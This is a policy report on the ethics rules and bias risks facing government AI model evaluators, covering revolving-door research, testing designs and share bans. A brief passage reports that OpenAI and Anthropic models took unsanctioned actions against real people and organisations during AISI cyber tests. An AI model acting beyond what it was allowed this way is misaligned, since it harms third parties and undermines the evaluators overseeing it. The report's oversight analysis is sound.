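Alemanno's main criticism is that each EU institution largely polices its own staff. The European Parliament wanted the ethics body created in 2024 to cover career staff as well as politicians, but the Commission resisted, and the body covers only members of the institutions. He considers the lack of outside scrutiny most serious when officials take unpaid leave to work for companies connected to their old duties. They can return afterwards, and the institution that employs them must check them again for conflicts.

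### Ruth's offer from Lab A

Eighteen months after joining the government, Ruth has sold her Lab A shares and recently tested one of Lab A's models. Lab A now wants to hire her to prepare its next model for government tests. The job would use almost everything she has learned as an evaluator.

A CAISI evaluator must stop work on Lab A as soon as she shows interest in a job there, but she can take the job and start immediately. She may never try to influence the government about the model she tested. The lab's next model is probably a separate matter, so she could discuss it with her former colleagues straight away if she wasn't paid enough to count as senior staff.

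At AISI, she is probably below the Senior Civil Service, so the Rules apply to her for one year. The department could make her wait, or let her join Lab A on condition that she does not prepare models for AISI's tests. It could also give her the same light conditions as Lowe. Nobody outside would see the decision.

The AI Office could stop her most easily, because the job relates directly to her recent work and helping a lab prepare for the Commission's tests could plausibly conflict with the Commission's interests. It could forbid this job for two years after she leaves, or approve a different job at Lab A that is unrelated to evaluations.

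| Question | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must she do while considering the offer? | Stop work affecting Lab A | Tell her manager, who should take her off Lab A's models | Report the interest and stop work on Lab A's models |
| Can the government forbid the job? | No | It can impose a waiting period or conditions | Yes, for up to two years |
| Could she start the next day? | Yes | Yes, if the department approves in time | Only if the Commission has already approved |
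| May she discuss the next model with her old team? | Probably | Depends on her conditions | Depends on her conditions |
| May she contest her earlier test of Lab A? | Not with the federal government, ever | Not while a lobbying ban applies | Not if the Commission forbids it |
| May she use secret test tasks at Lab A? | Depends on classification, trade-secret law and any agreement she signed | No, with no time limit | She may not disclose them, with no time limit |
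| What could happen if she broke the rules on contact? | Prosecution | Probably very little | Disciplinary action, with little practical effect |

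## Does a past or future employer bias an evaluator's findings?

Research on other officials suggests that a past or future employer can bias an evaluator's findings. Patent examiners are easier on firms that later hire them, and accountants at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, catch fewer errors when their old firm did the audit. But SEC lawyers who later leave for private practice seem, if anything, tougher than colleagues who stay. None of these studies covers people who test AI models, so their relevance depends on how similar the work is.

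### Why a hoped-for job could make an evaluator softer or tougher

Economists have two main theories about officials who hope to work in the industry they oversee. One, called capture or rent seeking, is that officials go easy on possible employers to win their favour. The other is that they work harder, because a strong record is the best way to show their skills. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, call this the human capital hypothesis. They point out that the outcome depends on why employers hire former officials. An employer that wants technical skill will prefer the official who found the most problems, while one that wants influence at the agency may prefer the official who caused it the least trouble.

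A frontier lab might prefer to hire either a tough evaluator or a lenient one. A tester who gets past its safeguards in an afternoon has shown a skill the lab's own security team needs, and has given the lab a chance to fix the problem privately. But the same tester could lose the lab's goodwill by writing a public report that delays a launch. An ambitious evaluator might therefore test rigorously but soften the report. This is a guess, but if it's right, impressive technical findings wouldn't prove that the report was impartial.

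A former employer has less to offer an evaluator than a future one, unless the evaluator hopes to return, so the main worry with past employment is loyalty. The counterargument is that people who know how a company works also know where to look for its mistakes.

These theories are hard to test because officials and employers choose each other. If an official was generous to a company and later joined it, the official may have been generous in the hope of a job or out of admiration for the company, or the company may have noticed a friendly official and made an offer. The better studies try to separate these explanations.

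### Evidence that officials favour future employers

The US patent office provides some of the most detailed evidence. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Law firms handle most applications for inventors and recruit heavily from the patent office. The office assigns applications within each speciality more or less at random, so examiners can't pick easy ones from firms they like.

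Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. The lower figure comes from comparing each examiner's decisions on a future employer's applications with the same examiner's decisions on other firms' applications, so it can't be the result of generous examiners being more likely to leave.

Several other findings make it less likely that this leniency came from admiration for a particular firm. Examiners who later left also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they might well have applied for jobs. They favoured firms near their old university too, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The leniency towards future employers was greater in years when law firms were hiring many examiners. Patents that examiners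 granted to a future employer later received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents, which suggests the inventions were weaker.

Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern in the data as explicit deals with examiners. Bans on explicit bargains, and on negotiating while testing, therefore wouldn't stop an AI evaluator from trying not to annoy a lab they might apply to in two years.

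Credit ratings show a similar but smaller effect. Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and their analysts often go on to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark and found that departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, but apparently not other companies' ratings. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

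### Evidence that officials work harder

The hope of a better job can also improve an official's work. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, studied 24,406 ratings by 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's. The ratings were for securitised debt, which is made by bundling loans and selling them to investors. She measured each rating's accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected it. A separate team made those corrections, so the analysts couldn't protect their own records.

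Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products were 78% more likely to move to a prestigious investment bank, an increase of 5.5 percentage points. Kempf also tested whether the prospect of such a job made analysts more accurate. The test used changes in banks' demand for staff and the departures of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated other products. Both affected an analyst's chances of leaving but did not make the ratings easier. When the chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

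But Kempf also found signs of favouritism. Analysts who were optimistic about one bank's deals were more likely to join that bank, although general optimism didn't help them get a bank job. According to the economics site ProMarket, she argues that analysts rarely rate a future employer before moving there. In her sample, 13% joined a prestigious bank whose deals they had personally rated. The same argument doesn't apply to AI, because where five labs account for most of the testing, an evaluator who leaves for a lab has probably tested its models.

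SEC lawyers are the best example of officials who seem to get tougher. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about false accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms.

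Lawyers who later joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC did better on all three measures. Compared with lawyers whose future employer had a median level of specialisation, those whose future employer was at the 75th percentile won 28% more in damages, and were 6.8% more likely to see criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive. Defence firms have an obvious use for tough former prosecutors, who can defend the firms' clients.

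There were exceptions among lawyers heading for specialist firms. Those based in Washington were weaker on some measures, as were those whose new firm already employed many former SEC staff. For both groups, contacts at the agency may matter more than skill in court. The study also covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so it can't show whether a lawyer persuaded the agency to drop a case before then.

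Evidence from banking supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 current and former US bank regulators. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have done so if they were trading leniency for jobs. The researchers admit that the test is somewhat naive, since it doesn't connect any regulator's decisions to that person's next job. Banks in trouble may also need more people who understand the rules, however those people behaved in government.

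### What a pay threshold reveals

Most of these studies infer which officials wanted to leave from who later left. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) instead observe the incentive while officials are still in their jobs, using the pay threshold above which former US officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. An official who wants to keep their value to a private employer has a reason to stay just below that threshold.

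In payroll records covering 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021, the researchers found unusual clusters of salaries at 33 agencies just under the threshold above which officials face limits on contacting former colleagues after they leave. They estimate that 49% of staff at those agencies accept about $6,400 less in pay to stay under it. That is a lot of money to give up for the right to contact former colleagues, so many of these officials must take the prospect of a private job seriously.

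The 33 agencies issued fewer rules than other agencies, and their rules required less paperwork. But agencies differ in too many ways for that comparison to prove much. The SEC provides a better test, because its staff were exempt from the restriction until 2013. Once the restriction applied to them, their salaries began to cluster below the salary threshold, and lawyers paid above it, whose outside job prospects had worsened, increased their enforcement activity.

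This finding and the earlier SEC study could both be right, because they measured different things. deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pursued cases that the SEC had already filed, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured enforcement activity more broadly. A lawyer with good outside prospects could start fewer cases and still pursue each one hard. Similarly, an evaluator could test a model thoroughly for cyberattacks but never suggest a test for the less fashionable danger that worries the lab.

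Kalmenovitz and colleagues also built a model to predict what would happen if Congress changed the restriction. Extending it to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. The effects are small partly because officials can keep their pay low enough to avoid the restriction. Most of CAISI's testers probably earn too little to need to do this.

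### Evidence on former employers

The study most relevant to recruits from the labs is *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024), which examines accountants at the SEC. It uses the career histories of more than 250 of them and the outcomes of over 19,000 reviews of companies' financial statements. Most of the accountants had worked at one of the four big accounting firms, which audit most public companies, so they often reviewed statements that their old firm had already approved.

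The researchers looked at statements known to contain an error because the company later had to correct them. Review teams with a member from the auditing firm were about 30% less likely to catch the error than teams without one. The accountants from the auditing firm asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that turned out to be wrong. When they did ask, the company was less likely to correct its figures as a result.

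Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, notes that the accountants' leniency appears even when the official has no financial stake and no continuing relationship with the old firm. Selling shares would therefore not have removed it. The leniency fades with time and is weaker among accountants who did other work between leaving the firm and joining the SEC. But it can last for several years, and the SEC restricts these reviews only in an accountant's first year.

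Toynbee interprets the effect as professional loyalty, but shared training could also explain it. Someone who learned to audit at Deloitte may overlook the same things as Deloitte's current auditors, without any wish to protect them. The published summaries don't settle which is right, and an effect that fades over time would fit both. An AI evaluator who is loyal to a lab should not test its models, but one who has only absorbed its habits could test them alongside someone with different training.

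Other evidence on past jobs is thinner. deHaan and colleagues also found that SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms were not systematically more lenient than their colleagues, but they had only 195 observations of a lawyer working on a case and could have missed a moderate effect. *The value of the revolving door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014) found that companies' share prices rose unusually when someone connected to them received a senior post in the US Defense Department. This shows that investors expected the connection to be valuable, though they may have been wrong. It doesn't show that the appointees did anything to help the companies.

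### Evidence on current ties

Experts often have financial ties to drug companies while advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the votes and declared interests of 1,379 committee members. The data covered 15 years and almost 16,000 votes, according to a press release from The Milbank Quarterly, which published the study. AJMC, a trade publication, reported from a later talk by the same researcher that members with a tie to the company seeking approval may be about 10 percentage points more likely to vote for its drug.

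Surprisingly, the bias appeared only among experts with ties to a single firm, not among those with ties to several. An expert who works for several competing companies may have no reason to favour any of them, or the experts most in demand may not want to risk their reputations. Either way, an evaluator who has worked at three labs may be less of a problem than one who has spent a whole career at one. But this pattern holds only on average, so it doesn't help a supervisor decide about Ruth, who owns shares in Lab A and whose husband owns shares in Lab B.

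An even closer tie existed in Germany, where the panel that enforced accounting standards let its senior staff sit on company boards. *Does Industry Employment of Active Regulators Weaken Oversight?* reports that companies became less likely to face enforcement after putting a regulator on their board, although their accounts showed more warning signs than before. This is the closest case in the research to Paul Christiano's position at OpenAI and CAISI, with the important difference that he has promised to stay out of all model evaluations.

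### How similar is this work to model testing?

| Officials | What resembles model testing | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| SEC accountants | They look for hidden faults in work that a former employer has approved | Accounting has fixed standards, and their old firm was the auditor rather than the company under review |
| Patent examiners | They are specialists with wide discretion, and better-paid employers know who made each decision | Each examiner makes many separate decisions, mostly alone |
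| Rating analysts | They judge how risky a complicated product is | They work for private agencies and can choose among many future employers |
| FDA advisers | They judge a product before it goes on sale | They vote on data that other people collected |
| SEC lawyers | Results depend on how hard they try | Their future employers defend the companies they prosecute |
| Bank regulators | They oversee firms that would like to hire them | The study compares groups and periods rather than individual decisions |

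The SEC accountants' work is the closest to that of AI evaluators. Like an elicitation team, they keep asking questions until they find something, and asking one fewer leaves little trace. The patent examiner study is the best evidence on the effect of a future job. Both studies found substantial bias in the ordinary work of fairly junior people, whom British disclosure rules and American lobbying limits largely don't cover.

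AI testing may also be less biased, for two reasons. Several people usually test each model, so a colleague may notice an attack that one evaluator missed. Many evaluators also accepted a lower salary because they worry about the dangers of AI, and that worry may make them less tempted to overlook a danger they find. It is less reassuring if they also believe that their old lab is the responsible one and its competitors are reckless.

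### What the AI testing record can and can't prove

Governments don't publish enough for outsiders to repeat these studies on AI evaluators. Many researchers have studied FDA advisory committees, partly because members' votes and interests are available. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review, includes 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022. AISI and CAISI do not appear to publish who ran each pre-release test or where those people used to work.

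Evaluators have disclosed some findings that were unwelcome to labs with which they had ties. On 4 August 2026 AISI announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). AISI changed its evaluation protocols and said the incident pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape". It named both companies even though it employs former OpenAI staff and its chair, Ian Hogarth, once invested in Anthropic.

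AISI has also found ordinary faults. Transformer reported that the system cards (safety reports that labs publish with new models) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI discovered. These findings make it very unlikely that AISI's staff simply protect their old employers.

Tough reports can't rule out a smaller bias, because nobody knows what testers without ties would have found. Suppose testers without ties would find ten vulnerabilities in a model, and testers with a bias as large as the SEC accountants' would find seven. A report listing seven vulnerabilities would still look tough. The other three would become known only if someone else found them later, and even then people might attribute the omission to bad luck.

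The August announcement is also weak evidence because the incident would have been hard to keep quiet. It affected real people and organisations, and they or the labs might have made it public anyway. A finding that AISI could easily have left out would be better evidence of impartiality. The system cards have a different weakness because the labs write them. A lab has little reason to leave out a flaw it has already fixed, but it may describe an unfixed one less fully.

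Comparing the number of incidents for each lab wouldn't show whether evaluators were biased. If one company's model caused most of them, the model might be more dangerous, or AISI might have run it more often or given it longer tasks. A harsh result for one lab could also reflect bias in favour of a competitor.

The same caution applies to CAISI. According to Transformer, those system cards list no vulnerabilities from CAISI, but this doesn't prove that its former lab employees were lenient. CAISI has less than a third of AISI's staff, may have had less time with the models, and may have reported its findings confidentially.

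### Other pressures that would look the same

AISI and CAISI depend on the labs' goodwill for early access to models, so even testers who have never worked at a lab have a reason to avoid offending one. Private testing companies have the same problem. Labs can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press noted in its report on CAISI.

Politics can have a similar effect. When the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, CAISI's public criticism of the labs stopped too. A researcher counting critical reports would see them fall suddenly to zero, whatever the testers were finding. In May, the Commerce Department had also removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated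 Press.

Political pressure could also make an evaluation harsher. The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic in the spring of 2026, so officials who wanted to please the administration might have welcomed bad results for Anthropic's models. If a former Anthropic employee at CAISI had objected to such a result, their manager could easily have mistaken a fair objection for loyalty to the company.

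These explanations make different predictions about who will be lenient, which gives researchers a way to tell them apart.

| Source of bias | Who would be affected | Which models would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A past job | People who worked at a lab | That lab's |
| A hoped-for job | People who plan to leave | Those of labs that are hiring |
| Dependence on access | Everyone at the testing body | Those of labs that might stop cooperating |
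| Political pressure | Everyone, especially whoever decides what to publish | Those of companies the government favours |

Comparing evaluators within one institution is therefore the best way to look for personal bias. Two people at AISI who assess the same model under the same managers feel the same pressure to keep the lab's goodwill, so that pressure would not explain a consistent difference between evaluators with and without ties to the lab.

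Comparing institutions could help measure how dependence on labs for access affects evaluators' findings. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, so it depends less on a lab's goodwill than AISI does. If both tested the same model and AISI's conclusions were regularly milder, dependence on access would be one plausible reason. But their methods and staff also differ, and a confident conclusion would require many such comparisons.

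### A test that could detect bias

A testing body could check its evaluators for bias by having two people independently score the same transcripts, which are complete records of what a model did during a test. An outside panel would first choose transcripts in which the model had clearly done something dangerous, such as attacking a computer outside the test, and mix in an equal number of harmless ones so that scorers couldn't succeed by flagging everything.

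Two people would score each transcript, one who used to work for the lab that made the model and one who had never worked for a lab. Neither would see the other's score. The same pair would also score transcripts from a different lab's models, because former lab employees might be stricter or more lenient than other people about every model. Only extra leniency towards the former employer's models would count as bias.

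The number of transcripts the study needs depends mostly on how large a bias it must detect. The 30% effect among SEC accountants is a reasonable starting point. Suppose a scorer without ties catches 60% of the dangerous transcripts. A former employee with a bias of that size would catch 30% fewer of those involving the old employer's models, or 42%, a gap of 18 percentage points. Both scorers would catch 60% on another lab's models.

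Two careful people will also disagree for reasons unrelated to bias. Assume that in each group of dangerous transcripts, exactly one of the two scorers catches the problem 38% of the time. For the former employer's models, this could mean that only the scorer without ties catches it in 28% of transcripts and only the former employee does in 10%. For the other lab's models, the figure would be 19% each way. The number of dangerous transcripts needed in each group is then approximately:

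(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.38 + 0.38) ÷ 0.18² ≈ 184

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The two 0.38s represent the disagreement in the two groups. More disagreement makes a bias harder to detect, so the study needs more transcripts.

That would be enough if every pair scored only one transcript from each group. In practice, each pair would score many, and one person's scores tend to be similar. If each pair scored 20 dangerous transcripts from each group and the correlation between results from the same pair was 0.05, the required sample would grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The study would then need about 359 dangerous transcripts in each group, which 18 pairs could score.

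Each of the 36 people would read 40 dangerous transcripts and 40 harmless ones, which would take one 40-hour week at half an hour per transcript. AISI might be able to spare the time, but it may not have 18 suitable testers who came from labs. CAISI, with perhaps thirty staff, certainly couldn't run the study alone. The two bodies have agreed to share research and testing, so they could combine their results.

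A bias half as large would require four times as many transcripts. If this study found no bias, one as large as the accountants' would therefore be unlikely, but a smaller one could still exist. The assumed rates of agreement are guesses, which a short pilot study would improve. A statistician would probably want a few more than 18 pairs for safety.

Removing the names of the labs and models from some transcripts would help explain any bias. If former employees were lenient only when they knew the model came from their old lab, loyalty would be the likely cause. If they missed the same failures without knowing which lab made the model, shared training would be more likely. Some scorers would recognise the model from its style, so the study should ask scorers to guess the lab and analyse the correct guesses separately.

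Evaluators who know that someone is checking them for bias will probably be more careful. The testing body could reduce this effect by getting staff to agree in advance to occasional checks and then mixing the prepared transcripts into their routine work over several months. These checks wouldn't measure the effect of a hoped-for job, because few people would admit to hoping for one. But the testing body could keep the scores and later compare them with where people went to work, as the patent study did.

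Scoring is also easier to check than elicitation, where an evaluator has the most freedom to stop early. A full test of elicitation would randomly assign models to teams with and without lab ties and compare how often each kind of team found known weaknesses. If the success rates were again 60% and 42%, and each model went to only one team, the study would need about 118 model tests for each kind of team. A body that tested 25 models a year would take more than nine years to finish.

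A quicker but less conclusive check would be to record how long each tester worked on a model and how many different attacks they tried before giving up. The SEC accountants' bias was visible in similar records, which showed that they asked fewer questions and accepted the answers more readily. If a lab's former employees regularly gave up sooner on its models than their colleagues did, a manager could ask someone else to continue the test before the model's release.

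## What would stricter or different rules cost, and what would they gain?

Stricter rules on shares would probably deter fewer recruits than government salaries already do. Some American regulators have long banned their staff from owning shares in the companies they oversee, and a testing body could adopt the same ban fairly easily. But a ban wouldn't reduce an evaluator's loyalty to a former employer or hope of a future job, and the remedies for those are less well tested.

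### What a recruit gives up in pay

AISI's researchers can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The maximum on the ordinary US federal pay scale was about the same in 2025, but most of CAISI's testers probably earn less. The EU pay scale for contract agents at the AI Office reaches very roughly €110,000 a year before allowances, and these staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax.

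The labs don't publish comparable figures, but many AISI employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work at AISI, according to The New York Times. Such packages may cover several years, so this example assumes that Ruth earned $1m a year at Lab A. On AISI's top researcher salary, she would give up $805,000 a year before tax, or about $1.2m over the eighteen months before Lab A offers her a job.

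### What a recruit gives up by selling shares

If Ruth can sell her $3m of shares at the market price, the sale itself costs her only tax. Any further cost depends on how the share price changes afterwards. The table, which ignores tax, compares keeping the shares for eighteen months with selling them and buying a diversified fund that grows by 5% a year, which would leave her with $3.23m.

| Lab A's share price after 18 months | Value if she kept the shares | Effect of having sold |
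|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | $1.50m | $1.73m better off |
| Stays the same | $3.00m | $0.23m better off |
| Rises by half | $4.50m | $1.27m worse off |
| Doubles | $6.00m | $2.77m worse off |
| Triples | $9.00m | $5.77m worse off |

The last row is realistic, since Anthropic's share price more than tripled between its tender offer in April 2026 and its listing in November. But nobody could have been sure in April that it would, and not every lab is doing as well. The valuation OpenAI is seeking has fallen by more than a tenth since September.

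Whether the sale looks expensive therefore depends on what the recruit expects. If Ruth thinks the shares will either triple or fall by half, she would expect to lose money by selling only if she puts the chance of tripling above 23%. A financial adviser would probably tell her to sell most of them anyway, since they are a large part of her savings. But people who join frontier labs often expect AI to advance very quickly, so they may be more optimistic about the shares than other investors. The rule could then deter them more than its average cost would suggest.

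### Do ethics rules put recruits off?

No study appears to have measured how stricter rules would affect the recruitment of AI evaluators. Ian Hogarth told The New York Times that selling his Anthropic stake "wasn't a trivial decision" because he had a mortgage, but he sold it and stayed in the job. His case can't show how many people the rules deter, because people who decline a job rarely explain why in public. Kalmenovitz and colleagues predicted that a longer limit on contacting former colleagues would barely affect recruitment, but their model covers ordinary federal staff, few of whom own millions of dollars of shares in one company.

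Fear of losing staff can weaken a rule, as it did at the National Institutes of Health, the main US medical research agency. In 2005, many of its scientists objected to a new ethics rule that would have made them sell their shares in drug companies, partly because they thought it would hurt recruitment. The revised rule required only senior staff to sell, according to a headline carried with Pink Sheet's *Conflict Of Interest Rule Mandates Annual Reporting By FDA Employees* (2005). Copying that compromise would be a mistake at AISI or CAISI, where fairly junior people choose the attacks and decide when to stop testing.

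Some people argue that a testing body free of all ties to the labs would lack the skill to test their models. This is a good argument against refusing to hire former lab employees, but a much weaker one against making them sell their shares, because they would keep everything they know. A time-limited hiring ban might also exclude fewer people than it seems. A ban on hiring anyone who had worked at a lab in the previous two years would have excluded Collin Burns but not Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI about three years before he joined the US government.

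Useful skills also come from outside the labs. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues say that testing AI properly takes experts in fields as varied as mental health, privacy and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Few of those experts will have trained at a frontier lab.

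### Banning shares in the labs

The FDA has a stricter rule than section 208, which often lets officials keep shares if they recuse themselves. According to the FDA's *Fact Sheet*, its employees, their spouses and their minor children may not own shares in a company that gets at least 10% of its sales from products the agency regulates. The ban also covers companies with no sales yet if their research is likely to lead to such products. The FDA tells recruits that the ban includes private companies, and advises them to speak to its ethics officials before accepting a job so they know what they must sell.

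The FDA allows a few exceptions. Employees may own diversified mutual funds, and those too junior to file a disclosure report may own up to $15,000 of shares under certain conditions. Employees may also keep a pension or other benefit from a former employer if keeping it wouldn't bar them from work central to their job. A version of that last exception for AI evaluators would have to explicitly exclude vested shares, or it could let former lab employees keep the holdings the ban is meant to remove.

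Two other regulators have similar bans. The SEC has long barred its staff from owning any security issued by a company it directly regulates, and in 2024 it extended the ban to funds that concentrate on such companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a list of forbidden securities every year and gives staff 90 days to sell. Its ban covers mainly people whose work affects nuclear companies, and leaves out lower-grade staff in human resources and IT.

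An NRC-style list would suit CAISI better than the FDA's 10% test, because Alphabet may earn less than a tenth of its revenue from AI models. Its main benefit would be closing the gap that lets an Anthropic shareholder test OpenAI's models or write a general benchmark that both companies will use. It would also cover small private holdings without requiring anyone to decide whether a test will affect their value.

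The ban would be hardest on couples like Ruth and her husband. It would no longer be enough for Ruth to stay out of tests of Lab B's models. Her husband would probably have to give up his equity in the lab, or she would have to turn down the job.

A ban also needs somebody to enforce it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Prohibited Security Ownership Process* (2021) found that, of 60 employees whom the ban might cover, 51 had no form on file stating whether they owned banned securities. The sample wasn't random, and a missing form doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule. But the two offices involved disagreed about who should collect the forms, and one employee had held banned securities for five years without knowing about the restriction. CAISI has perhaps thirty staff, so it could check everyone each year.

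Even perfect enforcement would not address evaluators' loyalty to their former labs. The SEC already had its share ban when Kubic and colleagues found that its accountants were lenient toward their old firms.

### Blind trusts

An official who sets up a blind trust hands investments to an independent trustee, who buys and sells without telling the official. Politicians often use these trusts, and Rishi Sunak had one as prime minister. A trust becomes blind only once the trustee has replaced the original investments with others the official doesn't know about.

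This makes it a poor remedy for a single large holding. Ruth would know that her trust started with $3m of Lab A shares. If a lock-up stopped the trustee from selling, she would know that the trust still held them. Once the trustee could sell, she would have to guess whether it still did. If she thought the chance was even, her expected loss from a 1% fall in the share price would be $15,000 instead of $30,000.

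American rules treat the original shares in a trust as a conflict until the trustee reports that they are gone, so the trust removes the conflict no better than an ordinary sale would. A fixed-price agreement like Hogarth's works better for shares that nobody can sell yet.

### Tax relief on forced sales

Tax relief lowers the cost of selling without weakening the rule that requires the sale. American officials can already get this relief through certificates of divestiture, which postpone the tax. Both the FDA's fact sheet and the NRC's *Security Ownership Restrictions* mention the certificates to staff who have to sell.

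If Britain offered relief on the same terms, it might be worth roughly $320,000 to Ruth over ten years, more than a year and a half of AISI's top researcher salary. The Treasury would bear that cost, and AISI would not have to raise anyone's pay. The relief would be politically awkward, since ministers would have to defend a tax break for someone with $3m of shares. It would also do nothing for recruits with little to sell.

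In the United States, a less burdensome improvement would be to extend certificates of divestiture to recruits who have accepted an offer but not started work. Selling their holdings early removes the conflict before it can affect any work.

### Paid cooling-off periods

A government could bar evaluators from joining a lab for a while after they leave and pay them during the wait. Former European commissioners, for example, face a cooling-off period of at least two years and can receive 40% to 65% of their old salary for up to two years.

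A testing body could afford the pay. If ten AISI researchers a year left for labs, paying each the top salary for twelve months would cost £1.45m, a little over 2% of the institute's annual budget. Paying three people who left CAISI could cost up to $585,000, or about 6% of a $10m budget. The evaluators would bear the larger cost. Ruth would receive $195,000 for the year instead of the $1m a lab might pay, and some recruits would refuse the government job for that reason.

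A six-month wait would halve both costs and might keep most of the benefit, because labs release new models every few months and knowledge of a model's weaknesses quickly goes out of date. It would make it harder for a lab to hire an evaluator who had just tested its model, though evaluators could still hope for a lab job later.

### Public recusal registers and mixed teams

The US government already publishes ethics agreements in which senior nominees promise to sell certain assets and stay out of certain matters. A testing body could publish a similar register for its evaluators, so that outsiders could ask why someone with a tie to a lab had worked on its model. But foreign spies or criminals could use the names to find people with access to dangerous findings. A safer register would leave out names and report, for example, that two of the seven testers had worked for the lab and that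 neither had scored the results. It would still miss undeclared ties, such as friendships.

Changing how teams work would reduce bias without anyone having to admit to it. A former Lab A employee could advise on how to attack Lab A's model, while a colleague with no ties decided when the team had tried hard enough. Blind scoring would then hide the lab's name from whoever judged the transcripts, and could also be used to measure bias. In many drug trials, a committee similarly decides whether a patient had a heart attack without knowing which treatment the patient received.

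Stricter rules would mainly require more time and staff. If scoring takes one of an evaluator's five weeks on a test, having a second person repeat all the scoring adds 20% to the work. Checking a random quarter of the transcripts would add 5%. Elicitation is harder to make blind than scoring because the tester is talking to the model.

### Training evaluators outside the labs

A government that trained more evaluators itself would have more people with no former employer to protect. The NRC has its own technical training division, and AISI has already hired people such as Xander Davies without lab experience. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) favoured more federal support for independent testing, possibly including money for education. Respondents to its consultation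 had warned that there weren't enough qualified evaluators.

Training ten graduates for two years at £70,000 each per year would cost £1.4m, about as much as the paid cooling-off period for ten AISI researchers. But a course on frontier models could be out of date before its students finished, because the models change faster than reactor designs do. Students would also need access to recent models and expensive computing power, and the labs could still hire the best graduates.

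### Independence rules for private auditors

American states are now writing conflict-of-interest rules for private auditors of AI companies. These auditors depend on the labs even more than government testers do, because the labs also pay them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote one of the new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators were saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also described an imbalance of power between outside evaluators and the labs.

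A California law, *AB 1405* (Bauer-Kahan, 2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. A registered auditor may not have an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit. An auditor also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked at the company and had material responsibility for what the audit covers. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead.

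An earlier version of the law, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have barred auditors from having any financial interest in the audited company apart from their pay. Another would have barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law dropped both bans, so an auditor can accept a job at the lab days after signing the report.

Of the three states with frontier AI laws (California, Illinois and New York), only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they comply with the law's safety requirements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other,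 and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The audit report must name everyone involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer then publishes the report, but may remove details for reasons such as security or trade secrets.

Neither law limits the dollar value of the shares an individual auditor can hold. Both place their main financial restrictions on the auditor, which will often be a company, so it is unclear how they apply to its employees. A lead auditor with $3m of a lab's shares would probably fail California's test. In Illinois, the audit firm might be able to disclose the shares and still assign the lead auditor, unless professional auditing standards prevented it.

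| Question | California | Illinois | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the tester own shares in the lab? | Probably not a large stake | Unclear, but the report must disclose conflicts | Only small public holdings, without a waiver | The manager decides |
| May they test a lab they left six months ago? | Not if their old job involved what the audit covers | Yes | Only with authorisation | The manager decides |
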